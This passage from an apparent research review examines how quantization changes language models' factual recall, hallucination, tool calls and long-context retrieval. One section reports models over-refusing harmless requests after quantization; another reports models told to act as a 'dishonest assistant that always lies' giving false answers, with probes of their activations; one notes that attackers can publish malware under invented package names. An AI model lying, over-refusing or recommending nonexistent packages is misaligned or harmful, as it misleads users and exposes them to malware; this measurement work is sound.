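Copies with 5 or more bits scored about the same as the original. Migdał found little loss in good 4-bit copies, a drop at 3 bits and a steeper drop at 2 bits.

Quantizing the model to 4 bits loses much less recall than switching to a smaller model with the same file size. Migdał's companion post, *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*, lists the popular Q4_K_M file at 17.1 GB and the original at 54.7 GB, 3.2 times as large. According to Li's trend, a model with 3.2 times fewer weights would score about 8 points lower.

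Migdał suggests that light rounding removes only unneeded detail, while heavy rounding does more harm than training a smaller model because the rounded weights aren't re-optimized for the training data. The amount of knowledge per weight may also matter. Li cites estimates that models store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per weight, which would fit in four bits but might not fit in two. This is only a rough argument, since rounding isn't designed to keep the facts and discard the rest.

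The test could easily have missed a small loss at 4 bits. Scores on the first two tiers are close to 100% and scores on the last two are close to zero, so mainly the middle three can show moderate damage. If a copy lost five points on each of those three, its overall score would fall by only 2.1 points. If a tenth of the 1,400 answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error would be about 0.85 points. A real loss of two to five points on the middle tiers could therefore go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of about that size on LRE, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

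Migdał also concludes that the most obscure facts disappear first. The last two tiers provide little evidence either way, because the original model answered only about six and eight of their 200 questions correctly, and Li thinks some correct answers in the seventh tier are lucky guesses. The third, fourth and fifth tiers are more informative because the original model answered about 157, 76 and 20 questions correctly. Losing rarer facts first would fit Hua and colleagues' finding that uncertain answers change most easily.

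Factual recall did not clearly degrade before other abilities. Migdał found that copies with 4 or more bits scored close to the original's 70.8% on 120 competition mathematics problems. Two 3-bit copies scored 73.3% and 54.2%. In blind comparisons of drawings the copies made in code, the judge couldn't reliably tell 4-bit copies' drawings from the original's, but the 2-bit copies clearly did worse.

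### A formula for facts, application and reasoning

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, compared the sensitivity of facts and reasoning more systematically. They quantized Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights with GPTQ, varying the number of bits, the group size and the amount of calibration text. They then fitted this formula:

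−ln(a) = A × N^α × (log₂ B)^β × (log₂ C)^γ × G^δ

Here a is accuracy after a correction for guessing, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). N is the number of weights, B the number of bits, C the number of calibration passages and G the group size. The left side is a loss, which is zero when every answer is right. The constant A and the four exponents come from the data, separately for three kinds of task:

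- **Memorization** means recalling an exact fact, as in the trivia test TriviaQA.
- **Application** means using knowledge in a given context. Zhou and colleagues include MMLU here, although many of its questions ask for plain facts.
- **Reasoning** takes several steps, as in the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

For memorization, the fitted version is

−ln(a) = 2,080 × N^−0.315 × (log₂ B)^−0.964 × (log₂ C)^−0.040 × G^0.064

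The exponents are hard to compare directly, so the table below converts them into the increase in loss from three changes.

| Change | Memorization | Application | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 bits to 3 | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| From groups of 32 weights to 128 | 9% | 10% | 13% |
| From 1,024 calibration passages to 8 | 5% | 3% | 4% |

Reasoning is the most sensitive to bit width and group size, and memorization is the most sensitive to the amount of calibration text. Only the bit-width result is statistically clear. The 95% confidence interval for the bit-width exponent is −1.52 to −1.19 for reasoning and −1.08 to −0.85 for memorization. For calibration text, the interval for memorization is −0.078 to −0.002, which includes the estimates for both other tasks.

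The results for Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights weaken both conclusions. Their bit-width exponents were much closer together, at −1.60 for memorization, −1.46 for application and −1.65 for reasoning, and reasoning, not memorization, had the largest calibration exponent. The data suggest that quantization harms factual recall no more than reasoning, but not that it always harms recall less.

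The formula also poorly predicts how much accuracy is lost in going from 8 bits to 4. For Qwen3-8B, with 128 calibration passages and groups of 128, it gives a memorization accuracy of 49% at 8 bits, 34% at 4 and 26% at 3. The 15-point loss at 4 bits is far larger than the one to six points in most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, probably because only five of the 165 configurations behind the fit used 8 bits, so the curve mostly reflects the difference between 4 and 3. The memorization predictions were off by an average of 9.5 points for Qwen3-32B, a larger model that Zhou and colleagues had kept out of the fit, compared with 2.2 points for the models in the fit.

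The order was clearer at 2 bits. In models with at least 4 billion weights, small quantization groups and plenty of calibration text preserved some memorization and application, but reasoning collapsed regardless of the settings.

### Exam subjects and fictional characters

In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared broad and specialized knowledge in six models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They tested broad knowledge with C-Eval, 13,948 Chinese exam questions, and specialized or "long-tail" knowledge with RoleEval, 6,000 questions in Chinese and English about people and fictional characters. They compressed the models with three 4-bit methods and with pruning, which set half of the weights in the main tables to zero.

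Most of the compressed models kept a larger share of their original score on C-Eval than on the Chinese part of RoleEval. The gap was modest under quantization and wider under pruning. This only weakly supports Migdał's finding that obscure facts are lost first, because the two tests differ in subject as well as obscurity. Compression might affect knowledge of chemistry and knowledge of a television character differently even if the facts were equally rare. The share of the original score also isn't adjusted for guessing, so the starting scores affect the comparison.

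### KL divergence in place of a factual test

Across the 55 copies, accuracy fell almost linearly as KL divergence from the original model rose (correlation −0.98). KL divergence predicted accuracy better than file size did. Anyone with the original and a compressed copy can compute it without writing test questions, so it might serve as a substitute for a factual test.

The badly damaged copies probably account for most of this correlation. If the 55 scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, a correlation of −0.98 would still leave a typical scatter of about 0.8 points around the line. That scatter is small compared with the drop at 2 bits, but it could easily hide the differences between good 4-bit copies.

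In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether KL divergence can rank quantized copies of a model. They used 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model from Mistral. Across all copies, the rank correlation between KL divergence and average benchmark score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral copies closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant.

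This result is partly circular because Nikolić and colleagues chose the cut-offs so that the remaining correlation would not be significant. When they instead kept every copy that scored at least 99% as high as the original, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. With only 16 to 22 copies in each group, a moderate correlation could still exist. Some of the researchers also work at ByteShape, which publishes its own quantized models and has an interest in how people rank them. Even so, one would expect this result if the good copies differ mainly by chance.

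Their explanation is that KL divergence reflects how many answers change, but not whether the changes help or hurt. If all 110 changed answers in the earlier example had been losses, accuracy would have fallen by 11 points instead of 1. Among the Qwen copies closest to the original, KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed answers, but −0.14 with the share of changes that were gains.

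KL divergence may be a better guide to accuracy loss on obscure facts than on the coding and mathematics tests that make up much of this benchmark suite. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so a changed program may still work. But a museum has only one founding year, and a model that gives the wrong year will rarely give the right one after quantization. More of the changed answers should therefore go from right to wrong. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test this. Their only broad knowledge test was MMLU, and the Qwen scores on it are unreliable because the model often ignored the required answer format.

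KL divergence is still useful for rejecting bad copies. In Migdał's mathematics test, copies with a divergence below 0.05 scored close to the original, and all those above 0.08 did worse. Choosing between two good 4-bit copies by their factual recall requires more than the 1,400 trivia questions. If a tenth of the answers change, a standard error of half a percentage point requires about 4,000 questions, which the original model should have a realistic chance of answering.

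## Invented package names and answers to misleading questions

The recall tests above score false answers and refusals alike as zero, so they can't show whether quantized models invent more. A hallucination rate counts only the false answers, and it can rise sharply while accuracy barely moves. Suppose someone puts the same 100 questions to a model and to its 4-bit copy:

| Outcome | Full precision | 4-bit |
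|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60 | 57 |
| False answer | 20 | 35 |
| No answer | 20 | 8 |

Accuracy falls by only 3 points, but false answers rise by 15, mostly because the copy declines 8 questions instead of 20. Subtracting accuracy from 100 would give error rates of 40% and 43% and hide most of the change. False answers rise from 20% to 35% of all questions, and from 25% (20 of 80) to 38% (35 of 92) of the questions the model answers.

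Researchers don't agree on what to count as a hallucination. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the rate as how often a model answers when it should have declined. In one of its tests, every question lacks the evidence needed to answer it, so even a true answer counts as a hallucination. Automatic marking can also inflate the rate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer that doesn't match the answer key may still be valid.

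Quantization changes how readily models decline to answer, but not in a consistent direction. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) used questions that offer "Can't be determined" as an answer. An 8-bit method made SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open model, choose that option wrongly 16 points more often, while Qwen3 1.7B at 4 bits chose it wrongly less often in all eleven question categories. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found the same inconsistency with NF4, which raised refusals of harmless requests by 22 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered them by 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

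### Go packages that do not exist

Programmers build on packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues) describes how models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can then publish malware under the invented name and wait for someone to install it.

Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, tested whether quantization makes such inventions more common. They asked five Qwen models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, for shell commands that install packages for the programming language Go. They derived 5,435 prompts from questions on the forum Stack Overflow and 974 from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that they reworded to suit any programming language. GPT-4o wrote another 1,746 prompts, the Paraphrase set, from descriptions of real Go packages. The researchers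 used bitsandbytes to make 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the models.

A Go package's name is usually a web address, often on the code-hosting site GitHub. Haque and colleagues sent a request to each address and counted the package as hallucinated if they couldn't reach it. The package hallucination rate is the number of such names divided by all the names the model produced. These are the rates, in percent, on the Stack Overflow prompts:

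| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.6 | 43.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.5B | 46.2 | 44.2 | 62.9 |
| 3B | 33.3 | 0.0 | 92.1 |
| 7B | 34.0 | 34.1 | 10.2 |
| 14B | 30.5 | 29.2 | 37.1 |

In Haque and colleagues' tests, quantization raised the rate of invented package names in some models and lowered it in others. At 8 bits, the rate rose in two models and fell in three. At 4 bits, it rose by 7 points in the 14B model and fell by 24 points in the 7B model. Haque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that quantization "consistently increases package hallucination" and describe the rise at 4 bits as dramatic and often catastrophic. Those claims fit the 0.5B model but not the table as a whole.

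The 3B model's increase from 33% to 92% is also weak evidence, because the baseline was probably calculated from only a few package names. At 8 bits, the model named only 90 packages for the 1,746 Paraphrase prompts, and rates of exactly one third and zero are typical of very small counts. The 4-bit copy named 1,568 packages on Stack Overflow.

The number of names changed in the other models too, so the rates come from very different sets of output. The 1.5B model named 21,439 packages at full precision and 7,550 at 4 bits. Its invented names fell from about 9,900 to 4,750, but the rate of invented names rose because real names fell more, from about 11,500 to 2,800. The 7B model went from 4,185 names to 1,655. Its low rate at 4 bits may mean that the 4-bit copy named packages only where it was likely to be correct, or that it kept repeating a few well-known ones.

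Malformed output explains part of the rise. Haque and colleagues sorted the names from the 4-bit 1.5B copy by type. On Stack Overflow, 1,372 of the hallucinated names were file paths and 961 were other strings that aren't web addresses, together about half of the total. An attacker can't publish a package under a file path, so these are broken commands more than invented packages. Of the remaining names, 46% don't exist, the same as the full-precision rate. But the full-precision model may also have produced file paths, and removing those would lower its rate, so some increase could remain.

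The Paraphrase prompts give better evidence of a real increase. Only about 16% of the hallucinated names there were file paths or similar strings. Excluding those strings, the 4-bit copy of the 1.5B model still has a hallucination rate of 61%, compared with at most 46% at full precision. On the same prompts, the rate was also higher at 4 bits than at 8 for the 7B model (60% versus 51%) and the 14B model (59% versus 48%).

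The checking method adds further uncertainty because it can mistake real names for invented ones. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that Go can sometimes download a package from an address that doesn't respond to an ordinary web request. Modules that come with a programming language can also be mistaken for invented packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, across eight models writing Python, the rate of invented packages was 32.3% without a correction for such modules and 24.7% with it.

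Haque and colleagues don't state their 4-bit settings. The bitsandbytes library defaults to FP4, which is somewhat less accurate than NF4, the other 4-bit format it offers. FP4 might have made the results a little worse, but it is unlikely to have raised the 0.5B model's rate from 41% to 96% by itself. Wang and colleagues' 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Qwen2.5-7B lost less than three points of factual recall. A rate near 100% suggests instead that the quantized 0.5B model no longer produces usable commands. Reading a sample of its output, or repeating the test with another 4-bit method, would probably confirm or rule this out.

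### Calls to tools an agent doesn't have

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested models as customer-service agents, which look up records and make changes by calling software tools by name. The agent receives a fixed list of tools, so a program can check with certainty whether a call is outside the list, which avoids the problem of checking web addresses. Each model attempted 114 telecom tasks four times, and the 4-bit copies used AWQ.

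| Model | Calls outside the list, 16-bit | Calls outside the list, 4-bit | Tasks solved, 16-bit | Tasks solved, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.5% | 38.3% | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 19.3% | 23.1% | 54.2% | 50.7% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0.4% | 0.5% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.3% | 1.2% | 98.2% | 96.3% |

The increases are statistically significant in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B but not in the other two models. At 8 bits, the rate didn't change significantly in any model.

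Quantization made existing mistakes more frequent and added almost no new ones. Only 0.18% of the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B's calls outside the list used a name that the original model had never called. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding mostly changes the model's choice when two options score almost equally, so a model that was already close to making a mistake makes it more often. The second Gemma model doesn't fit this explanation well, since it started with the same error rate and barely changed.

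The share of solved tasks hid the damage because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends an attempt, and the agents usually recovered. If the benchmark had allowed only two failed calls, Gemma-4-31B's success rate would have fallen by 16.7 points instead of 1.3.

Jang and colleagues call these errors tool-name hallucinations, but nearly all the names belong to real tools that only the simulated customer can use. Confusing the agent's tools with the customer's is a milder error than inventing a package that has never existed, and quantization may affect the two errors differently.

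### Common misconceptions and instructions to lie

False answers to ordinary questions are harder to count than invented package names, because someone has to judge what each answer asserts. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) combined several tests of truthfulness and ran them on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights, quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ or AWQ and to 2 bits with two versions of AQLM.

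In the simplest test, a model judges whether a statement such as "The city of Jilin is in China" is true. Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.2% at full precision, 96.8% with 4-bit GPTQ and 95.1% with AWQ, while one 2-bit version scored 68.5%. On a set of 4,450 more ambiguous claims about common knowledge, the model scored 77.0% at full precision, 74.9% with GPTQ and 76.0% with AWQ.

The AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B was an exception among the 4-bit models. It scored 70.4% on the ambiguous claims, compared with 78.5% for the original model, and 73.7% on pairs of statements joined by "and", compared with 91.8%. The GPTQ copy scored slightly above the original on both. On Wang and colleagues' recall questions, accuracy had collapsed in a GPTQ copy of this model but not in the AWQ copy, so neither method seems to harm this model consistently.

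Fu and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds. It has multiple-choice and free-text versions. GPT-4o judged whether each free-text answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative.

| Model | Version | Multiple choice | Truthful, free text | Informative, free text |
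|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full precision | 58.7 | 60.1 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ 4-bit | 56.5 | 59.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ 4-bit | 56.7 | 59.2 | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | Full precision | 52.1 | 67.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | AWQ 4-bit | 51.2 | 64.7 | 55.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | GPTQ 4-bit | 48.7 | 64.4 | 52.8 |

After 4-bit quantization, Llama-3.1-8B gave only four to seven more untruthful answers, which could easily be chance. Its informativeness fell by about four points, so the quantized copies may have become more evasive, the opposite of what happened to the copy in the worked example. Llama-2-13B gave 26 to 28 more untruthful answers, which lowered its truthfulness by more than three points. That drop is probably real, because the standard error would be about 1.4 points if 15% of its answers had switched between true and false.

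The informativeness scores are hard to trust, though. One 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.2%, compared with 27.5% for the original, with almost the same truthfulness. Rounding to 2 bits is unlikely to make a model more useful. It may have changed the answers to a style that GPT-4o rated higher, or made the model decline less often.

Fu and colleagues also tried DoLa, an existing technique that picks each word by comparing the predictions of earlier and later layers. It raised the AWQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.5 to 65.9 on multiple choice, above the original model's score without DoLa. It also raised the original's score, to 66.5, so it improves truthfulness on this test in general rather than specifically repairing quantization damage.

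In another experiment, Fu and colleagues put an instruction before each true-or-false question. The honest instruction told the model that it always tells the truth, the neutral one that it judges correctness, and the deceptive one that it is a dishonest assistant that always lies. Each also had five rewordings, for a total of eighteen instructions. Answers stayed fairly stable under the honest and neutral instructions, but the deceptive ones often led to false answers, and results varied greatly with the wording.

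The abstract calls quantized models "very susceptible" to such prompts, but the full-precision models were susceptible too, so the experiment doesn't show that quantization makes models easier to mislead. A model that answers falsely when told to lie is following its instructions, which is a different problem from inventing an answer without being told to.

Fu and colleagues tested whether the models still represented the truth while answering falsely. They recorded the activations just before each "True" or "False" and trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each layer to separate true statements from false ones. They then tested the probes on a topic not used in training. In the upper layers, the probes were almost always right for both the original Llama-3.1-8B and its AWQ copy, and the deceptive instructions made little difference. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer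 Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) likewise found that activations distinguish true from hallucinated answers in three chat models in NF4.

So a probe can still separate true statements from false ones using the activations of a model rounded to 4 bits, at least for simple statements. But a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use when it answers, so this evidence doesn't establish that the model internally "knows" the truth, as Fu and colleagues describe it. The statements also supply the fact in question, so separating "Jilin is in China" from a false alternative doesn't show that a model can produce the name of an obscure museum's founder.

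### Recognizing a false answer and avoiding one

Lee and colleagues tested the widest range of model sizes, from 1 to 405 billion weights, and concluded that quantized models struggle with "hallucination detection". Their only test of this was multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and the losses were small. With 4-bit AWQ, Llama-3.2-1B lost 1.2 points, Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.2, Llama-3.1-70B lost 0.2, and Llama-3.1-405B lost 1.2. The 8B result closely matches the 2.2 points that Fu and colleagues measured with the same method.

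Lee and colleagues support their conclusion by comparing two sizes of Llama-2. The 4-bit 13B model scored lower on TruthfulQA than the 16-bit 7B model, although it did better on most other tests. But most of the TruthfulQA gap existed before quantization. At full precision, the 13B model scored 43.95 and the 7B model scored 45.32. Quantizing the 13B model with AWQ lowered its score by only 0.3 points.

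This test requires a model to recognize a true answer among several, which is also a different skill from producing one or declining to answer. A model might choose "1997" over "1963" as a museum's founding year but write "1995" when asked an open question. Another might be poor at choosing between supplied answers but rarely invent one, because it usually declines to answer open questions. A multiple-choice score that stays stable or falls therefore doesn't establish whether hallucination has increased.

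Even as measures of recognition, such tests depend heavily on the scoring method. Abbas and colleagues quantized eight models with fewer than two billion weights to NF4 and tested them on 2,000 items from HaluEval, each of which pairs a correct answer with a hallucinated one. For SmolLM2-1.7B, they measured the change in accuracy in four ways:

| Scoring method | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of each answer's text, averaged over its tokens | +9.8 points |
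| Log-probability of each answer's text, summed over its tokens | +0.8 points |
| Choice of a letter, correct answer always listed first | −13.6 points |
| Choice of a letter, averaged over both orders | −7.3 points |

All the changes except the second are statistically significant. Depending on the method, an author could report that quantization made this model much better at rejecting hallucinations, much worse, or neither.

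Part of the disagreement arises because some models favor an answer's position. At full precision, the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second, so it was choosing the first option almost regardless of content. NF4 significantly changed how often models picked the first option in all eight cases, raising the rate in five and lowering it in three. If the correct answer always comes first, such a shift looks like a change in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, scoring the text of the answers showed no significant change in any of the eight models.

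### Languages other than English

Hallucination rates before and after quantization are hard to find for languages other than English, even in work from 2026. *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026) examined invented answers in Burmese and Armenian, but compared model sizes and prompting strategies rather than levels of precision.

The closest evidence comes from tests of bias and safety. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compared languages across five quantization methods. Scores varied more in English than in French on a test of preference for stereotyped sentences, but English was more stable on questions about social groups and on harmful requests. Which language quantization affects most therefore depends on the test, and none of these tests measures how often a model invents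 facts.

If quantization mainly amplifies existing errors, as it does in Gemma-4-31B, hallucination might rise most in the languages where a model already hallucinates often. Testing this would require asking the same questions in several languages before and after quantization, and counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately.

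## Finding facts in long prompts

A language model can recall facts from its weights or find them in its prompt, for example in a contract or a page of search results. Quantization could harm one of these abilities more than the other.

Two experiments tested both abilities and got opposite results. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the activations of four models with about 2 to 4 billion weights to 4 bits. With the best settings, the models lost 10 to 23% of their original score on trivia questions, at most 6% on questions about a short passage, and 8 to 15% on questions about documents of up to 8,000 tokens. The lost trivia answers were mostly obscure, which supports Migdał's view that models lose obscure facts first. Each model lost 43 to 51% of the questions that it alone could originally answer, but three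 models lost only 6 to 9% of the questions that all four could answer, and the fourth lost 19%.

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, found the reverse when they rounded only the weights. The 4-bit methods lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.1 points when models wrote biographies from memory, but by up to 16 points when models searched prompts of 64,000 tokens or more. Prompt length probably explains much of the difference, since a short passage contains few wrong answers that a model could confuse with the right one.

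### 9,700 tests on five models

Mekala and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 at 7, 32 and 72 billion. Their 9,700 tests came from five sets:

- **RULER** (900 tests) hides one or more values, such as 32-character codes, in a long English text and asks the model for them.
- **ONERULER** (7,800 tests) does the same in 26 languages. In half of the tests the text contains only decoys, and the model has to reply that the answer is missing.
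- **NoCha** (723 pairs) asks which of two claims about a book is true.
- The rest are 100 biographies and 150 short stories, which the models write from short prompts.

A third of the RULER and ONERULER tests use 8,000 tokens, and the others use 64,000 or 128,000.

Averaged over all models and test sets, the two 8-bit methods lowered scores by 0.2 and 0.8 points. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered them by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7 and NF4 by 6.9. These averages understate the harm to retrieval because scores on some of the other tests had little room to fall. On NoCha, for example, the original models scored about 30%, where guessing would score 25%.

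The statistical model that Mekala and colleagues fitted to the RULER results implies these accuracies for a typical model and task, in percent:

| Prompt length | Full precision | AWQ | GPTQ 4-bit | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| 64,000 tokens | 77.9 | 76.9 | 71.5 | 63.6 |
| 128,000 tokens | 60.2 | 52.4 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

The accuracy losses grow steeply with prompt length, partly because the shortest tests are too easy to show much loss. Quantization made wrong answers two to four times as common on those tests, but they were still so rare that accuracy barely changed. Length itself also seems to matter, because the losses with GPTQ and NF4 roughly doubled between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, where the original models were already far from perfect. *LinQuant* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Nemotron-H, which has a different architecture, using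 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The loss was larger at 8,000 tokens than at 4,000, especially when the model had to tell several keys apart.

Other RULER results for Llama-3.1 vary widely. According to Red Hat's *how well do quantized models handle long context tasks* (2024), 4-bit copies of the 8B and 70B models kept over 99.5% of the original score at most lengths up to 64,000 tokens, but 85% and 88% respectively at 128,000. Mekala and colleagues apparently used the same GPTQ files, yet the 8B copy lost 21 points over the two longer lengths. The difference may come from the choice of tasks, since they used three retrieval tasks, while Red Hat, which was testing its own files, averaged over all of RULER's categories. *CAGE* (2025), which promotes a competing method, reports an average for the 8B model of 88.3 at full precision, 65.1 with 4-bit GPTQ and 41.5 with round-to-nearest.

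### Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B

On ONERULER's long prompts, NF4 lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen2.5-72B's by 0.6. The paper's abstract says that Llama lost 32% "on the same task" on which Qwen remained robust, but the body gives 32% as Llama's average loss over all tasks, so the ONERULER figures are the clearer comparison.

Excessive caution can't fully explain Llama's collapse on ONERULER. The NF4 copy did become more evasive, as the share of its biographies with no checkable claims rose from 29% to 52%. But a model that always replied that the answer was missing would still pass half of ONERULER, so it would lose at most 50 points, and Llama lost more. The NF4 copy could still find facts in long English texts, since it lost no more than 10 points on RULER.

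Unusually large weights may be part of the cause. Qin (2024), in *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization*, found weights as large as 93 in the first layers of Llama-3-70B and 92.5 in Llama-3.1-70B. The largest weight in the corresponding table of Llama-3-8B was 0.05. When each row has a single 8-bit scale, a weight of 93 makes the gap between representable values about 0.7, far larger than an ordinary weight. Both 70B models lost accuracy even at 8 bits, while Qwen2-72B, the predecessor of Mekala's Qwen model, did not. Using a separate scale for each smaller group of weights, in under 3% of the weight tables, restored the lost accuracy.

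NF4's small blocks should contain most of this damage. Nobody has shown that the remaining damage is enough to cause the collapse, or explained why it would not affect English. Qin's finding might also explain why Llama-3.1-70B did worse at 8 bits than at 4 on the Finnish health records, if the 8-bit copy used one scale per row.

Mekala and colleagues suggest a different reason why long prompts are vulnerable. Llama and Qwen models encode a token's position by rotating some of its activations, and rounding errors in this step may build up over a long text. *Q-ROAR* (2025) offers some support for this. Quantized copies of Llama-2-7B stayed close to the original at 4,000 tokens, but clearly fell behind once a technique called YaRN had stretched the positions to allow longer prompts. However, YaRN can't explain the contrast between the two large models. Mekala and colleagues applied it to Qwen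 beyond 32,000 tokens, but the model that collapsed was Llama-3.1, which handles 128,000 tokens without it.

### 26 languages

In English, the three 4-bit methods lowered scores on ONERULER's long prompts by between 2.1 and 4.6 points. NF4 lowered scores by 14 points in the 21 other languages with large Wikipedias, and by 8.4 points in the four with small ones (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). Mekala and colleagues conclude that scores in other languages can fall by up to five times as much as in English.

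Most of this gap comes from Llama-3.1-70B, which lost 59 points with NF4. Weighted by the number of languages, the NF4 losses average about 13 points over the five models, and Llama-3.1-70B contributes about 12 of those. The other four models lost about one point on average, though some may have lost more and others gained.

AWQ and GPTQ did almost as much harm in English as in other languages. The largest losses that Mekala and colleagues report for other language groups are 4.7 points with AWQ and 3.8 with GPTQ, close to the range for English. They found the losses statistically significant only outside English, but English is just one of the 26 languages and so has far fewer tests, which makes a loss of the same size harder to detect. Across all prompt lengths, AWQ lowered the odds of a correct answer by 16% both in English and in the four languages with small Wikipedias.

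The type of script made no consistent difference. GPTQ did slightly more harm in languages with non-Latin scripts, while NF4 did more in Latin-script languages.

Mekala and colleagues found that, across all languages combined, NF4 lowered the odds of a correct answer by 39% with 8,000-token prompts, 55% at 64,000 tokens and 53% at 128,000, so the harm did not grow beyond 64,000 tokens. They did not test whether the gap between languages grows with prompt length.

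### Retrieval heads and self-repair

Each attention module has many heads working in parallel, and each head selects which earlier tokens to take information from. A few heads do most of the retrieval. *HydraHead* (2026) reports that switching off the most important 1% of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B made the model fail at finding hidden facts, while switching off random heads did far less harm.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied how the rest of a model responds to damage in these heads. They used short prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Their measure is the margin, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Three groups of components affect it:

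- **Retrieval heads** find "Mary" in the prompt and raise its score.
- **Copy-suppression heads** lower the score of the name that the retrieval heads have found. If retrieval weakens, they often suppress less, which offsets part of the damage.
- **Other heads and feed-forward networks** may contribute more than before and so act as a backup.

The last layer also rescales the activations, which changes the margin slightly. The total is

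loss at the output = loss from retrieval heads − reduced suppression − backup − rescaling

Gupta and colleagues switched off or weakened retrieval heads in six Pythia models, a family trained on the same text in the same order. They aimed for about the same direct loss in each model:

| Model | Loss from retrieval heads | Reduced suppression | Backup | Rescaling | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
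| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models corrected all of the damage, and slightly overcorrected, but in the larger models more than half of it reached the output. Most of this difference appears between 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights, and the two largest models are nearly equal, so these results don't predict what happens at 70 billion.

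Gupta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of small models favour the right name too strongly and that later heads correct this by suppressing that name. A small model would then have more suppression to lose when retrieval fails. Suppression was about 25% of the margin in the 410M model and 5% in the 12B model. But the excess in the middle layers disappeared when the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with "John", so this explanation is tentative.

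They then rounded only the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million weights to 98% at 6.7 billion. Ordinary quantization also rounds the components that repair the damage, which could weaken the repair in small models too.

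Using higher precision for the retrieval heads may not be enough to prevent the harm. Sathyanarayanan and Xu traced the retrieval damage from 4-bit activations to a few dozen attention heads, but keeping those heads at 8 bits did not repair it.

### Model size and tolerance

Large models are commonly found to tolerate quantization better, and Gupta and colleagues' results conflict with that finding less than their title suggests. They compared models after roughly equal damage, but rounding two whole models to 4 bits may damage the larger one less. Suppose rounding lowers the retrieval heads' contribution by 1.0 in a small model and 0.5 in a large one. If 55% of that reduction reaches the output in the small model and 91% in the large one, the losses are 0.55 and 0.46, so the larger model still loses less. Rounding had surprisingly little effect in two of the Pythia models, where the direct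 loss stayed below the target of 0.5 even with 40 heads rounded in the 1.4B model and 170 in the 2.8B model.

A smaller margin also does not always produce a wrong answer. The 12B model's original margin was about 4.3, so a loss of 0.58 would leave most answers unchanged.

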